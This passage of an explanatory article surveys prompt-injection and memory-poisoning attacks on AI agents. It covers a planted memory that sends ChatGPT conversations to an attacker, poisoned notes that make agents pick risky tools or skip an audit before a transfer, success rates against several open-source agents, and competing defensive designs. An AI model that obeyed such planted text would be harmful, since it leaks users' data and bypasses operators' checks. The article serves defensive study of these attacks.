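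The filter would not help with the colleague's email. It would pass both the honest request to move a meeting and a polite request for the salary file, since neither contains a forbidden phrase. It might block an email in which the colleague warns staff about prompt injection and quotes a typical example. Another rule forbids certain requests to change an answer's format, though a user might reasonably make them.

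Despite its name, the method works quite differently from CFI. The prompt filter blocks only what it lists as forbidden, whereas CFI doesn't have to recognise an attack because it stops everything that isn't explicitly permitted. Alam and colleagues describe the method as inspired by CFI, not directly transferred from it, and acknowledge that paraphrased attacks may get past the filter. They also say that the filter covers only single requests and would need to be extended to handle chains of tool calls, where an agent's control flow lies.

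### Stored text that redirects later tasks

Many agents have a long-term memory made up of notes that the harness saves in one session and shows to the model in later ones. In a memory poisoning attack, hostile text gets into these notes. The agent writes the note in the normal way, so the attack, unlike a buffer overflow, does not corrupt the storage.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. A hostile document or website could plant instructions in the app's saved memories, and the app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

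Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often such attacks work on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In each test, the agent worked on a task that involved hostile text. The researchers checked whether the text's message had entered the agent's memory, then started a new session and asked a related question. The last row of the table multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results:

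| Average over types of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stored the hostile message | 34% | 67% |
| A stored message influenced the later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened | 5% | 43% |

Hermes saves notes more freely and loads them automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its notes only when the model searches them. The features that help an agent remember therefore also help an attacker. Both agents used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and some tests gave them the hostile text directly instead of through a tool, so the rates may differ in real use.

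Detectors often missed hostile text that looked like an ordinary fact, such as a false web address for renewing a Wi-Fi login. The best detector caught 84% of attacks with more obvious signs of manipulation but only 43% of those without them. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve its overall detection rate.

Xu and colleagues studied whether stored text can change an agent's control flow. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with tools from two popular agent frameworks, and gave each agent a safe and a risky version of the tool it needed. An attacker used ordinary conversation to plant a preference for the risky version in the agent's memory. In a new session with an ordinary task, the agent chose the risky version 97.2% to 100% of the time. It never chose that version when its memories were clean or harmless.

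Stored text also changed the order of tool calls, for example by making the agent skip an audit before a transfer. These attacks succeeded 52.8% to 69.4% of the time. Telling the agent about its mistake helped only briefly, and it relapsed in every test because the malicious note was still in its memory. Such a note is easier to remove than a model's disposition, since someone who finds it can delete it.

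The experiment's set-up made the attack somewhat easier. The agents' standard instructions gave stored preferences priority, although removing this instruction lowered the success rate only slightly, to 94.4% for two of the models. The attacker's text also entered the conversation as a user's preference, which an assistant should normally respect. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a stored preference can steer an agent, but not how often an attacker could get one stored.

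As a defence, Xu and colleagues kept system rules and user preferences in separate stores and told the model that the rules took priority. The risky tool still won this often:

| Framework | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

Most failures occurred because the model received both texts and treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. The texts were stored separately, but only the model's judgement enforced that separation.

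A check modelled on CFI could be better at preventing the skipped audit. The company knows in advance that an audit must come before a transfer, so the harness can refuse the transfer until the audit has run. An agent that takes open-ended requests can't have a complete control-flow graph, but agents that follow fixed procedures can have at least part of one.

Attackers don't seem to use memory poisoning widely yet. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, a threat-intelligence specialist says security researchers have done most of the demonstrations. He recommends recording where and when each memory came from, and reviewing or expiring memories from doubtful sources.

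### A deputy, an employee or an operating system

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. David C instead treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that outsiders will always be able to trick. David C's main design advice is that ordinary software should limit what the system can do, and that a model reading someone's text should temporarily have only that person's privileges. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

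The rule about privileges works quite well for the colleague's email. The assistant could move a meeting the colleague is also allowed to move, but it couldn't open a salary file the colleague isn't allowed to see. The harness would have to identify who wrote the email, though, and a task that combines texts from several people could leave the assistant with hardly any privileges.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, so the company limits the size of refunds and uses software to flag suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent that they would place on a human in the same job. This comparison suits injections that read like ordinary business mail.

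An attacker can test attacks on an agent in private, which is rarely possible with a person. Anyone with access to the product can try hundreds of versions of an email, and one that succeeds may then work on thousands of copies of the same model. Controls designed for one employee may therefore be too weak for an agent, particularly if they limit each transaction but not the total.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls. They recommend giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, granting permissions narrowly, and keeping logs that the agent can't alter.

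In one test, four open-source agents each faced up to 16 attacks, delivered through messages or hostile skills. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. Of the attacks that applied to the other agents, 11 of 16 succeeded against NemoClaw, 7 of 15 against Nanobot and 7 of 12 against IronClaw. None of the four agents kept different users' sessions properly apart. Where developers had applied sandboxing thoroughly, it blocked many attacks on the host, which supports the advice to borrow from operating systems.

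The comparison is less helpful when the attack uses permissions the agent needs. An operating system normally lets people send their own files to anyone, even if someone has tricked them into it. Treating the agent as a user would protect other people's files from it, but wouldn't by itself stop it from emailing out a salary file that the agent's owner can read.

### Where the advice conflicts

The deputy and employee comparisons lead to different rules for refunds. A customer has no right to issue a refund, so under the NCSC post's rule, an assistant that has read the customer's complaint couldn't issue one either. OpenAI's approach would allow refunds up to a limit. With a limit of $50, a thousand false claims could cost the company up to $50,000, which it might accept in return for faster service. The stricter rule is better for a salary file, where no such limit makes sense because even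 one leak is serious and nobody can undo it.

Another conflict is over how much the model should see. The operating-system view favours small, separate contexts, so that hostile output from one tool can't influence the next. But a model that sees only one email may be unable to tell that it contradicts the rest of the correspondence, and OpenAI cites missing context as one reason screening fails. Separate contexts seem safer when ordinary software can check the action, but the model may need to see more when the danger is a false claim in a summary.

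The sources also disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. Pant and colleagues expect a long programme of layered defences and new architectures, like the one that contained buffer overflows. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Companies can't rely on either of the first two forecasts now, so they should not give payroll access to an assistant that reads mail from outside the company.
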